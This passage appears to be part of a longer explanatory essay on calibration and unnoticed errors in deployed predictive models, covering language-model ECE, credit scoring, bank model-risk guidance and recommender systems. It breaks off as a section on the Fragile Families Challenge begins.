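For multiple-choice questions, researchers can calculate a language model's ECE as they would a classifier's, using the probability the model gives each answer letter. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) did this with questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The base model's ECE was 0.007, and it rose about tenfold, to 0.074, after the model was trained to be a chat assistant.

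Those questions have definite answers, so a model that knows the material should be confident. Predictions about people also involve irreducible uncertainty. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 language models on such predictions. They turned US census records into short descriptions of people and had the models choose between two lettered answers to questions such as whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

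The probabilities were very informative about who earned more, but they were widely miscalibrated. Base models overestimated the uncertainty, while instruction-trained models were overconfident. So the base GPT-4's excellent result on exam questions doesn't mean that base models in general are calibrated about people. When Cruz and colleagues instead asked the instruction-trained models to write the probability as a number, calibration improved substantially, with a small loss in predictive power. The models still had information about uncertainty after instruction training, but that training had made the probabilities of the lettered answers a poor guide to it.

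In the newest results, calibration varies widely between models. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) had two frontier language models and Jev answer questions about police reports of car crashes, and compared 2,465 answers with human labels. One language model had a calibration error of 0.0027, while the other and Jev both had errors between 0.02 and 0.03. The paper concludes that calibration is "a property of the individual model rather than of the paradigm". Three models on one dataset can't establish that in general, but they do show that a model restricted to fixed options isn't necessarily better calibrated than one that can write.

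### Is a narrow model better calibrated?

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) allows a fairly direct comparison. Its narrow models are encoders, networks that process text but don't write it, trained to label the emotion in a message. It compares them with three decision models, general-purpose models that return probabilities for whatever options a developer supplies. The table shows their ECEs before and after temperature scaling:

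| Model and test texts | As returned | Scaled with labels from the training source | Scaled with labels from the test source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders, familiar source | 0.129–0.134 | 0.047–0.052 | 0.047–0.052 |
| Encoders, new source | 0.195–0.226 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.059 |
| Decision models | 0.088–0.098 | – | 0.037–0.047 |

Before any correction, the narrow models were worse calibrated even on texts from the source they were trained on, but correction removed that difference. On texts from a new source, the encoders' calibration errors grew by about half or more. A correction based on the old source left those errors at 0.10 to 0.12, still higher than those of the uncorrected decision models. The encoders' error returned to 0.059 only when the correction used labelled texts from the new source.

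This suggests that good calibration comes from having labelled cases like those the model will be used on, rather than from having a narrow output. Developers of narrow models usually have some of these cases because they needed them for training, and Guo and colleagues' result shows how much one correction can then achieve. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) reports a similar result for several methods that classified images and texts from numerical summaries. Before correction, TabPFN was better calibrated than the other methods, but temperature scaling brought their ECE down to TabPFN's uncorrected level.

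The same correction works on general models. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), one decision model's ECE ranged from 0.055 to 0.466 across six sets of questions before scaling, and from 0.023 to 0.105 afterwards. A customer could infer very little from a vendor's average calibration about which end of that range to expect.

On familiar data, a recalibrated narrow model is often well calibrated, and probably better calibrated than a chat model with uncorrected option probabilities. It has no clear advantage over the best recent language models. When the data change, the correction can fail, and the narrow model may be worse calibrated than a general one. This comparison is hard to make precisely because outsiders rarely know what data a language model was trained on. Census records from a new region are clearly unfamiliar to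 a narrow model trained on other regions, but a language model may have trained on a lot of text about all of these regions.

The measurements also present language models too favorably, because they use probabilities that a chatbot's users rarely see. Even if a model had an ECE of 0.007, those users would get no warning that a particular statement was false.

### From benchmarks to use

Benchmarks can show that a shift can make a model's probabilities badly wrong, but not how often this happens in practice. Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks on which good models lost a significant amount of accuracy, so the average loss in their benchmark is not an estimate of what a typical company should expect.

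Benchmarks usually also freeze the model. The models trained on 2013 loans were tested on 2016 loans without any update, whereas a real lender might have retrained them, changed the approval cut-off or sent doubtful cases to staff. These steps could reduce the damage, but they could also add to it, because a lender's decisions change who applies and which outcomes it later sees. LendingClub's records cover only the loans it granted, so the experiment contains no evidence about rejected applicants.

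Most importantly, these experiments don't test whether a failure would go unnoticed. The researchers had every outcome before they started and could calculate an ECE the same day, which a lender in 2016 could not have done. Nguyen and colleagues concede that their monitor for tabular foundation models, which looks for harmful changes in the inputs, can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes without outcome data, and that it doesn't cover miscalibration at all. A lender whose model had an ECE of 0.08 could therefore misprice loans slightly for a month or for several years, depending on when somebody compared the predictions with what borrowers did.

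## Deployed credit models

To build a credit score, developers take a large set of credit files as they stood on a past date, say January 2023. They find out which borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next two years, and fit a model that predicts this from the files. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) lists five parts of a file that matter: the number of accounts, the length of the history, past defaults, how much credit the person is using, and the mix of account types. American scores don't use income, and the law forbids using race.

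The model estimates the log-odds of repayment, and the scoring company rescales this to a more convenient number:

score = a + b × ln(odds of repayment)

Suppose a score of 600 stands for repayment odds of 15 to 1, and every 40 extra points double the odds. Then 640 stands for 30 to 1, a default risk of 3.2%, and 560 stands for 7.5 to 1, or 11.8%. If a downturn halves everyone's odds, people with a score of 640 will repay as people with a score of 600 did before, but their files will still show 640.

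Before using the score, a lender tests it on files the developers left out of the training, preferably from a later period. It checks the ranking and the default rate in each band of scores. The next check takes much longer because it needs results from the lender's new loans. In this example, the developers have their outcomes in January 2025, and a lender might start using the score that July. The two-year results of its first loans arrive in July 2027, when the training files are four and a half years old. Some warning comes sooner, because a borrower who never pays is 90 days late within about four months, but many borrowers who default pay for a while first.

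### Rejected applicants

The lender gets even this late feedback only about people it lends to. Suppose the lender from earlier, which refuses anyone with a risk above 9%, misjudges two groups of 500 applicants:

| Group | Predicted risk | True risk | Decision | What the lender sees two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 4% | 15% | Approve | 75 defaults instead of 20 |
| Recent immigrants | 15% | 4% | Refuse | Nothing |

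If the lender gains $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $10,000 on each default, it loses $325,000 on the freelancers. It would have earned $280,000 by lending to the immigrants, 480 of whom would have repaid. The two mistakes cost it similar amounts, but only the first shows up in its records. When it retrains the model, the new data will include 500 freelancers and none of these immigrants, so the model can correct its mistake about freelancers but may keep making the one about immigrants.

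*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are missing because of how the cases were selected. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) explains that any test of the decision rule against recorded outcomes is biased for the same reason. A lender could report excellent results on its approved loans while refusing thousands of people who would have repaid.

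Lenders try to fill the gap with methods known as reject inference. One method gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble rejected ones. If a lender approves one in four applicants of some kind, it counts each approved applicant four times. This works if the other three would have repaid at the same rate, but a loan officer may have picked the one for reasons that aren't on the form. The method can't account for kinds of applicants the lender never approved.

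Another method is to use a model to predict the missing outcomes and then train on those predictions. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that a careful version of this beat earlier methods on a real credit dataset. But the predictions can repeat the mistakes of the model that made them. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, Crook and Banasik in 2004 tested the assumption behind reject inference and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

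Real information about the rejected applicants would be better. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that a lender might buy it from a credit bureau, though this can be unrealistic for some lenders. Even then, the lender learns only how the person handled a different loan. A trading program that declines to buy something can look up its price the next day, which is the situation *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* is about, but a lender can't look up how a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

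### Thin files

Blattner and Nelson used people's other loans to study rejected mortgage applicants, drawing on credit reports for 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. They counted an application as rejected if a mortgage lender had checked the person's credit and no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters, although some of these people may have changed their minds. They then looked at whether each applicant, approved or rejected, fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years. Among approved applicants, these defaults predicted mortgage defaults well.

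In one study, VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score, ranked applicants by risk less accurately if they were poor or from racial and ethnic minorities. Its AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which 0.5 is chance, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. The number of accounts in an applicant's credit file made a larger difference. The AUC was 0.85 for people with 10 to 14 accounts but only 0.72 for people with one or two, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two.

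The model could be the cause, if the patterns of the majority dominated its training. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of about 365,000 applicants, using logistic regression and two tree-based methods. These models performed about as well as VantageScore and had similar gaps between groups. Neither fitting a separate model for each group nor giving the groups equal weight in training changed the gaps much.

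The data explained much more of the gap. Blattner and Nelson sorted the files into nine kinds by thickness, past defaults, and whether they included a mortgage. Minority applicants more often had the kinds of file that predict poorly, which accounted for 0.025 of the 0.054 gap in the ranking measure, or 46%. For low-income applicants, the share was slightly over half. Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. A first default seems to be harder to predict for minority and low-income applicants, perhaps because their incomes are more volatile, but the evidence for that explanation is only suggestive.

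A lender should trust a noisy score less. In Blattner and Nelson's model of lending, a score *s* equals the applicant's true log-odds of default plus a random error. If the lender has no other information, its best estimate is

(h × s + h₀ × μ) / (h + h₀)

Here μ is the average log-odds in the applicant's group, h₀ is one divided by the variance of the true log-odds around that average, and h is one divided by the variance of the score's error. Suppose the average is −3, the variance around it is 1, and two applicants both score −2, which would mean a 12% risk if the score had no error. The first has a thick file and an error variance of 0.25, so the best estimate is −2.2, or a 10% risk. The second has a thin file, and the standard deviation of the error is 2.2 times as large, the ratio Blattner and Nelson estimate between minority and other applicants. The best estimate is then −2.55, or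 a 7% risk. A lender with a 9% cut-off should refuse the first applicant and approve the second.

A scoring model can make some of this adjustment itself, since it has access to the number of accounts, but the adjustment seems incomplete. Blattner and Nelson found that in groups with noisier scores, a given difference in score corresponded to a smaller difference in default rates than in other groups, as one would expect if the noisier scores were too extreme.

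A score based on a thin file is the closest parallel in credit to a language model's confident statement about a little-known subject. A score of 560 looks the same whether it is based on two accounts or twenty. But a ranking measure of 0.72 is still well above chance, whereas a language model that states a birthday it has never seen is guessing. Scoring a thin file also differs from extrapolation. The training data include plenty of thin files, so a check for unfamiliar inputs wouldn't flag another one. The model lacks information about the applicant, and retraining can't supply it.

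People with little credit history could build more by borrowing, but lenders often refuse them, so their history stays limited. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise credit scores would reduce the gaps in mortgage approval rates by up to half.

### Unreported student loans

A thick file can also mislead a model when its contents no longer mean what they did in the training data. In 2020 the US government paused payments on federal student loans and marked overdue loans as current, unless they were already in default. Payments resumed in October 2023, but missed payments stayed off credit reports for another year. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports the effects on borrowers who had been behind in 2019 but not in default. Their median score rose from 501 to 575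 within a year, and by the end of 2024 it was 103 points above its level at the end of 2019.

During the pause on student loan payments, a clean record was accurate because no payments were due, but it was weaker evidence that the borrower could afford to pay. After October 2023, millions of clean records were wrong. An analysis in Liberty Street Economics combined credit files with government loan data and estimated that 15.6% of student debt, owed by 9.7 million people, was more than 30 days overdue by the end of September 2024. On credit reports, less than 1% of student debt was seriously overdue. Any model that relied on those reports received false inputs and returned ordinary scores.

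The missed payments began to reach credit files in early 2025. Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) gives the average change for borrowers who were newly at least 90 days late:

| Score at the end of 2024 | Borrowers | Average change by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 |
| 620–719 | 2.0 million | −140 |
| 720 and above | 0.4 million | −177 |

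On the illustrative scale above, where each 40-point fall doubles the odds of default, a 140-point fall would multiply them by about 11. Most of these borrowers had probably not become that much riskier in three months, so much of the fall must reflect missed payments that the old scores had left out.

It is less clear how much harm the old scores did. More than half of the borrowers in the table already had scores below 620, so most lenders would probably have refused them. The other 2.4 million are more worrying, because many could have qualified for a mortgage, car loan or credit card while they were behind on their student loans. Liberty Street Economics doesn't compare predicted with actual defaults, so its figures can't show how many bad loans resulted.

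The new scores may have been too low for some people. Several commenters on the blog wrote that they had never received a bill or a warning, and a payment missed for that reason is weaker evidence of financial trouble than one missed in 2019. Other borrowers were in real financial trouble. Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) reports that about 3.6 million borrowers defaulted on federal student loans between October 2025 and March 2026. Of those with a credit card, 56% were behind on it. The borrowers' average score was already low in the autumn of 2024, at 567, before it fell to 476, so the scores had evidently still ranked borrowers by risk to some extent.

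A lender could not tell from one applicant's file whether that person had stopped paying, so the failure was silent in individual cases. But the pause in student loan payments was public knowledge, and anyone could have worked out that student loan records in general had become less informative. A lender could have given them less weight, but it would have had to guess how much less, because it had no outcomes from a comparable period.

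### Upstart's predictions and results

Upstart is an American company whose models assess and price loans that banks and investors fund. In the first half of 2026, 91% of its loans went through without staff involvement. In an annual letter published in 2024, Upstart divided its task into "model accuracy", which means ranking borrowers by risk, and "model calibration", which means adjusting quickly to the economy. This is close to the distinction between discrimination and calibration, and Upstart has had more obvious trouble with model calibration.

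Outsiders noticed a problem fairly early. S&P Global (2022) reported in March that David Chiaverini, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, had downgraded Upstart's shares. Packages of loans from 2021 seemed to be going bad faster than those from the previous three years. Chiaverini added that the model had not yet been through a true recession.

For later loans, Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) compares the returns Upstart now expects with the targets it set when the loans were made. The targets depend on predicted losses and on how many borrowers repay early, so defaults aren't the only possible cause of a shortfall. Upstart expects personal loans from five of the 12 quarters between April 2023 and March 2026 to fall short of target: the four from April 2023 to March 2024, and the last quarter of 2024. It expects an equal investment in all 12 quarters to return about 10.8% a year, in line with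 the overall target. Investors who bought loans throughout the period would therefore hardly notice the shortfalls, unlike those who bought only in 2023.

A company can also choose a more favorable comparison. In its letter on 2025, Upstart reported "exceptional credit performance" because loans from the eight quarters through the third quarter of 2025 returned an average of 7.09 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds. Three of those quarters are among the five whose loans Upstart expects to miss their targets. A risky loan can earn more than a government bond and still lose more money than the model predicted, so only the comparison with the targets tests the predictions.

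Upstart attributes the recovery since early 2025 to more cautious lending, a steadier economy and better models. Since 2023 it has published an index of economic conditions, which was about 1.5 in June 2026 against a baseline of 1.0, meaning that the economy was adding about 50% to the risk of its unsecured personal loans. Upstart calculates the index itself, so the index can't settle how much of a shortfall is due to the economy and how much to the model. Another annual letter, from 2025, described a back-test of Upstart's newer tools for adjusting to the economy, which suggested that they would have helped since 2022. That is mildly encouraging, but the developers already knew what had happened in those years.

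American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) describes how Upstart's credit model became stricter in the summer of 2025 after it detected what the company took for signs of economic stress. The conversion rate, the share of inquiries that lead to a loan, fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in one quarter. At the earlier rate, the same number of inquiries would have produced 16% more loans. The chief executive, Dave Girouard, said that the model was "overreacting" but that this was better than reacting too little, because the model had since returned to normal.

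This may well be right for Upstart's investors, but the default figures won't include any creditworthy people the model refused that summer. The overreaction was easy to notice because the conversion rate fell suddenly while applications were at a three-year high. A steady error of the same size would have caused no sudden drop. Upstart has since changed how it calculates the conversion rate and plans to stop reporting it in 2027, saying it no longer reflects the business well. Outsiders will then have one less sign of an overly strict model.

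### What bank regulators expect

Credit models get more scrutiny than most narrow models. American bank regulators published guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on models in general in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, and two other regulators replaced both with joint guidance (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

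The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes what a bank should do over the life of a model. Before using the model, the bank should test it on cases left out of training and on data from other periods. Experts with enough independence and standing to force changes should challenge its assumptions. Once outcomes are available, the bank should compare them with the predictions, for instance by back-testing. If the errors stay outside its set limits, the bank should consider recalibrating or rebuilding the model. It should also monitor whether changes in products, customers or markets have made the model less reliable, and make sure users understand the model's limitations.

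Banks that buy a model are supposed to do all this too, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. A bank that followed the guidance would have to compare predictions with outcomes itself, even if it were told that the model "cannot hallucinate."

However, the guidance is not binding. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators may still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI, on which the regulators plan to ask for comments, so for now banks have more detailed guidance for their credit models than for their chatbots. The guidance is also written for banks, whereas institutional investors, which are not banks, bought 61% of the lending on Upstart's marketplace in the first half of 2026.

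Upstart caught its shortfalls by comparing predictions with outcomes, and the analyst at Wedbush did something similar from outside. Both did so after borrowers had received the money. The same method can reveal the weakness of thin-file scores if a bank reports its results by thickness of file, as Blattner and Nelson did, because a single figure for all customers would hide it.

That check would have worked badly for the student loans, because the missed payments were absent from the outcomes as well as the inputs. A bank could still have checked whether borrowers with clean student loan records were paying their credit cards. Liberty Street Economics used a different kind of check and found the overdue loans in a second source of data. None of these accounts mentions a problem found by a bank's own model review, but this is weak evidence against such reviews, because banks rarely publish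 them and a model that a reviewer stops before launch leaves no public record of failure.

Back-testing can't find wrong rejections unless the lender approves some applicants the model would reject and records whether they repay. For example, the lender could approve 100 of the 500 immigrants at random, despite their predicted risk of 15%. The model's prediction implies about 15 defaults, but the lender would see about four, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The lender would have to wait two years for the result, and if the model had been right, the experiment would have cost about $65,000.

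## Deployed recommender systems

Recommenders usually work in stages, because scoring every item in a large catalogue for every user would take too long. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the stages at one of China's largest short-video apps. When a user opens the app, a retrieval stage picks several million candidates from billions of videos. A scoring stage predicts how long the user would watch each candidate and whether they would like or share it, then combines the predictions using weights that reflect the company's goals. The app sends the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores to the user's phone.

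If retrieval drops the video a user would have enjoyed most, the later stages can't bring it back. But there is no single right video to recommend. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), which describes a recommender built by the Chinese video company Kuaishou, a "good recommendation" is much harder to define than a correct solution to a mathematical problem. Someone who watches a cooking video to the end might have preferred to watch a football video or go to bed.

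A recommender can therefore be wrong in two ways. It can predict the wrong probability of a click, which the company can check by counting clicks. It can also choose an item when something else in the catalogue would have suited the user better. The company can rarely check this, because neither it nor the user finds out what would have happened with the other item.

### Click probabilities in ad auctions

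Where advertisers pay per click, platforms often rank ads by the revenue they expect from 1,000 views. *MCNet* (2025) gives the formula as

expected revenue = predicted click rate × bid × 1,000

Suppose ad A bids $1.00 per click with a predicted click rate of 3%, and ad B bids $0.50 with a predicted rate of 5%. The platform expects $30 per 1,000 views from A and $25 from B, so it shows A. If A's true rate is 2%, the platform earns only $20 and would have done better with B. It can discover the error quickly, because after 10,000 views it expects about 300 clicks, give or take 17, but gets about 200.

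Suppose the model's prediction of 3% for A is right, but it underestimates B, whose true rate is 8%. A wins the auction, although B would have earned $40. Nobody sees B, so the model gets no click data to correct its estimate.

Advertising companies take calibration seriously. *An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify* (2025) lists badly ordered ads, lost revenue and wrong prices among the effects of miscalibration. *CriteoPrivateAds* (2025), which presents data from the advertising company Criteo, puts calibration ahead of ranking accuracy for models that set bids. It measures calibration as the sum of the predictions divided by the number of positive outcomes. But this ratio can be one even when the predictions are badly wrong. If a model predicts a 2% click rate everywhere, and the true rate is 1% in one country and 3% in another where the same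 number of ads are shown, the ratio is one.

Errors of this kind seem to be common. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Meta that searches for groups of cases in which a model is miscalibrated and corrects its predictions for them. In live tests, the tool significantly outperformed a standard correction on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on another Meta system, it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) in 86%.

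A score that is well calibrated when the model produces it can also be badly calibrated by the time the company uses it. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, found this in Microsoft's search ads. Their model predicts whether an ad is relevant to a search, and they checked it against judgments of relevance rather than clicks so they could include ads that no user had seen. The same model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.016 to 0.019 at its output and 0.078 to 0.081 just before the auction.

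Between those two points, the system filters the ads. Suppose 1,000 ads have a score of 0.8 and 800 of them are relevant, so the score is calibrated. A filter then keeps 200 of these ads for reasons unrelated to the score, such as high bids, and only 145 of the 200 are relevant. The true rate among them is 72.5%, but each ad still has a score of 0.8. At Microsoft, the scores that reached the auction overstated relevance by 7.3 and 7.8 percentage points in the two regions studied, and filtering caused nearly all of this error. A test at the model's output, where companies usually test, would not have detected it.

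Somani and colleagues then recalibrated the scores just before the auction and compared the new system with the old one for 20 days. The new system showed 3.1% fewer ads in one region and 9.2% fewer in the other. Users clicked on a larger share of the ads they saw and returned less often to the search page straight after clicking. Revenue didn't change significantly, so the miscalibration had apparently done more harm to users than to Microsoft.

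Other evidence also suggests the financial cost of miscalibration can be small. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* used predictions that were already fairly well calibrated. Correcting them with the previous six hours of clicks made calibration worse in about a third of cases, and changed a simulated bidder's profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%. In the online marketplace described in *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (2026), other parameters in the ranking formula compensated for part of the miscalibration. A company may have little financial reason to look for errors of this size.

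### How mistakes confirm themselves

A recommender learns from what people do with its own recommendations. Suppose a user would click on 12% of the documentaries and 10% of the comedies they are offered. The loop could then run as follows:

1. The app shows the user 20 documentaries and gets at most one click. This has a 29% chance of happening. With one click, the app estimates the user's click rate for documentaries at 5%.
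2. It estimates the rate for comedies correctly, at 10%, and fills the next 1,000 places with comedies.
3. The user clicks on about 100 of them. Documentaries would have brought about 120 clicks.
4. The app retrains its model. The data now contain 1,000 more comedies and no more documentaries, so the estimate of 5% stays where it was.

A calibration check at this point would find nothing wrong, because the app predicted a 10% click rate for what it showed and the actual rate was 10%. If the app had instead overestimated the user's interest in documentaries, it would have shown more of them and corrected itself. The lender's mistakes about applicants were lopsided in the same way.

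The outcome is worse if the model learns only from what people chose and ignores what it offered them. The user's history now contains about 100 comedies and one documentary, which looks like strong evidence of a taste for comedy. The initial mistake came from a small sample, but the retrained model has a large sample that seems to support it.

Nobody can observe users' true preferences on a real platform, so researchers have studied these feedback loops in simulations. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users with fixed tastes and adds ten new items in every round. It compares four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that uses the users' true tastes.

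Recommenders trained only once made similar users' choices slightly more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the effect then faded. When retrained in every round, all four recommenders made users' choices more alike than the ideal one did, and the effect kept growing without a matching gain in how much users got out of their choices. The users whose choices converged most tended to be worse off. This simulation probably understates what recommenders can contribute, because its users already know roughly 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it.

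*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports a simulation based on real shopping and music data. When a fixed share of choices came from recommendations, each person's choices became less varied over time with every recommender tested. But a recommender that has correctly learned someone's narrow taste would also reduce variety, so the reduction is not necessarily an error.

Chaney and colleagues also identify a problem with how companies find mistakes. Developers often test a new recommender by checking whether it would have predicted people's past choices. The old recommender influenced those choices, so the test favors new models that resemble the old one. In the example above, a model that correctly recommended documentaries would score badly because the user's history contains almost none.

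### One extra video

Luo and colleagues studied a rare experiment that showed what a feed had been leaving out. In 2022, the Chinese app asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, it raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until it had sent the user one. This changed at most about one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations. In this group, 18.5% of users received one of the videos, compared with 2.3% of other users.

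Late-night use in the whole group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use rose by 2.18%. In the eighth week after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected too little evidence to change its estimate, as in the documentary example but on a larger scale. The app's own campaign accidentally supplied that evidence, and the recommender adjusted the feed.

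The experiment is strong evidence that a small change in what users see can have lasting effects, but weaker evidence for this explanation. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment in the feed was only 0.6% higher than in the control group, while the share of videos about games was 3.9% higher. Luo and colleagues point out that the categories that gained tended to be ones celebrity fans already watched. But people who stay up later may also watch different things, which would change their feeds even if the recommender had made no earlier mistake.

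Whether the old feed was mistaken also depends on the goal. The old feed was worse at keeping people watching, but the new feed was worse at getting them to sleep, which was the campaign's stated goal.

### New users and rare items

A recommender cannot distinguish a completely new user from everyone else, so its best prediction is the average, and it recommends whatever is popular. These predictions can be well calibrated across all new users. The list becomes misleading if the app gives it a heading such as "Chosen for you", because the recommendations are not specific to that person.

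New items are a harder problem. *A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recommenders on toy purchases and two other datasets. It measured how often the top ten recommendations included the item a user chose next. For SASRec, a widely used conventional model, the rate on toys was 6.7% for familiar users and 4.2% for new users with one to ten past choices. When the next item had not appeared in the training data, the rate was 0.1%. There were only 48 such toys, but the results were similar on the other two datasets, which each had more than 600 new items.

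A language model that lacks data about an obscure person tends to invent a detail, whereas a recommender that lacks data about a new item tends to leave the item out, and its list still looks complete. The maker of a new toy may notice that nobody is buying it, but can't easily tell whether people dislike the toy or have never seen it.

### Codes for items that don't exist

Ordinary recommenders only score items from the catalogue. Newer generative recommenders work more like language models. Rajput, Mehta and colleagues introduced an influential one, TIGER, in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023). TIGER gives each item a code of four numbers, such as (7, 1, 4, 0). The first three come from the item's description and run from general to specific, so the first might stand for hair products. The fourth separates items that share the first three. TIGER reads the codes of a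 user's past items and generates the code of the next item, one number at a time.

Each number in a code has 256 possible values, so there are about 4.3 billion possible codes. The catalogues that Rajput and colleagues used had only 10,000 to 20,000 items, so fewer than one code in 200,000 belonged to an item. TIGER could therefore produce a code that matched no item, but only about 0.1% to 1.6% of its top ten codes were invalid, depending on the dataset. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) says that generative models can "hallucinate" such codes, so engineers already use the word for systems that don't write text.

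Further training can make the problem worse. The *OneRec Technical Report* describes a significant rise in invalid codes after the developers introduced reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The report's favored explanation is that the penalties lowered the probabilities of some valid codes to the level of invalid ones. The developers added a reward for valid codes, but *ZeroGR* (2026) notes that such rewards make invalid codes rarer without ruling them out.

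Many systems therefore generate codes freely and then discard the invalid ones. Others use constrained decoding, which prevents invalid codes from being generated. The software stores all valid codes as a tree. At each step it looks up which numbers can come next, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to one. Suppose that after (7, 1) the model gives a probability of 0.5 to the number 4, 0.3 to 9 and 0.2 to 12, and that no item's code starts with (7, 1, 4). The software rules out 4 and raises the probability of 9 to 0.6 and that of 12 to 0.4.

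This makes every code valid but gives the model no new information about the user. It also makes the probabilities look more certain. The model had put half its probability on a nonexistent item, which might have been a useful sign of trouble, and the rescaling removes that sign.

Ding, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SIDScope*, tested the effect directly. They ran a trained TIGER model on 500 cases from a catalogue of tools, with and without constrained decoding, and had it generate 50 codes for each case:

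| Result | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid codes, out of 25,000 | 988 | 0 |
| Cases with at least one invalid code, out of 500 | 205 | 0 |
| User's next item among the 50 codes | 35 | 39 |
| User's next item among the top 20 | 21 | 21 |

Without the constraint, 4% of the codes were invalid. Rajput and colleagues' lower rates were for top-ten lists, which leave out the less likely codes. The constraint eliminated the invalid codes and found the user's next item in four more cases, but it made no difference to the top 20, which still didn't contain that item in 479 of the 500 cases.

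Those 479 lists weren't necessarily bad, because users might have liked other tools on them, and the test covered only one model and one catalogue. Still, it is the cleanest available test of whether restricting a model to a fixed set of outputs removes a failure or only its visible form. Here the restriction removed little more than the visible form. The invalid codes were also the easiest errors to handle, since a program can find them all by checking the catalogue, but that check can't detect a valid code for a tool the user doesn't want.

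Constrained decoding can contribute to bad choices. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) notes that its accuracy depends heavily on the first few numbers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model had 256 options for the first number, an average of 35 for the second and only 1.28 for the third. When only one option remains, rescaling raises its probability to 100%, however low its original probability was. This helps with familiar items, because the third number is nearly settled once the first two are right. With new items, the model tends to begin with numbers that belong to familiar items and can't go back to change them. TIGER found the next toy 6.5% of the time when it was a familiar item and 0.3% of the time when it was new.

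Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of values for each position from 256 to 32, which left more options at the later steps. The success rate for new toys doubled to 0.7%, but the rate for familiar ones fell to 6.0%. A model that generated product titles instead of codes had success rates of 3.1% for new toys and 4.2% for familiar ones.

Codes based on descriptions may be more useful as inputs than as outputs. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta have used them successfully in models that rank existing items, with better results for new items.

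Even a valid code may not identify a single product, because some systems leave out the number that separates similar items. In one such system, which Ding and colleagues tested on beauty products, more than a third of the generated codes belonged to several products, so the system needed another rule to choose among them.

### Which errors are silent?

Recommendations almost always look valid because the user sees a real product or video. If a generative model produces an invalid item code, the software removes it before anyone sees it.

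Recommender systems also give little warning that they may be wrong. Like a credit score, a click probability doesn't show how much data it is based on, and most users see only the order of the items anyway.

If a platform overestimates the click rate of an ad it shows, it can see this from the clicks within hours, so the failure is silent only if nobody compares predictions with clicks for the right group of ads. If the platform underestimates an item's appeal and never shows it, there is no outcome to check the prediction against. Errors of omission are therefore silent by all three tests and are probably the better parallel to confabulation, even though the recommender doesn't state anything false.

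Platforms can test for such errors much faster than lenders can, and they lose much less by doing so. In the documentary example, the app could give 50 of the 1,000 places to documentaries despite its low estimate. It would probably get about six clicks, which would raise the estimate from 5% to 10%, the same as for comedies. If the original 5% had been right, the app would have lost only two or three clicks by testing it. But the Chinese app chooses from several million candidates for each request and shows a user about 400 videos a day, so it can test only a tiny fraction of what it leaves out.

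## Deployed models of human behaviour

Courts use models to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, schools to predict whether a student will drop out, and shops to predict whether a customer will buy. How accurate these models can be depends on how predictable people are. The best-known attempt to measure this was the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition held in 2017.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

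*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) used data from a long-running study of American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The study's researchers had questioned parents, teachers and the children at intervals from birth to age nine, which gave 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families. They had also collected data at age 15 but not yet shared them.

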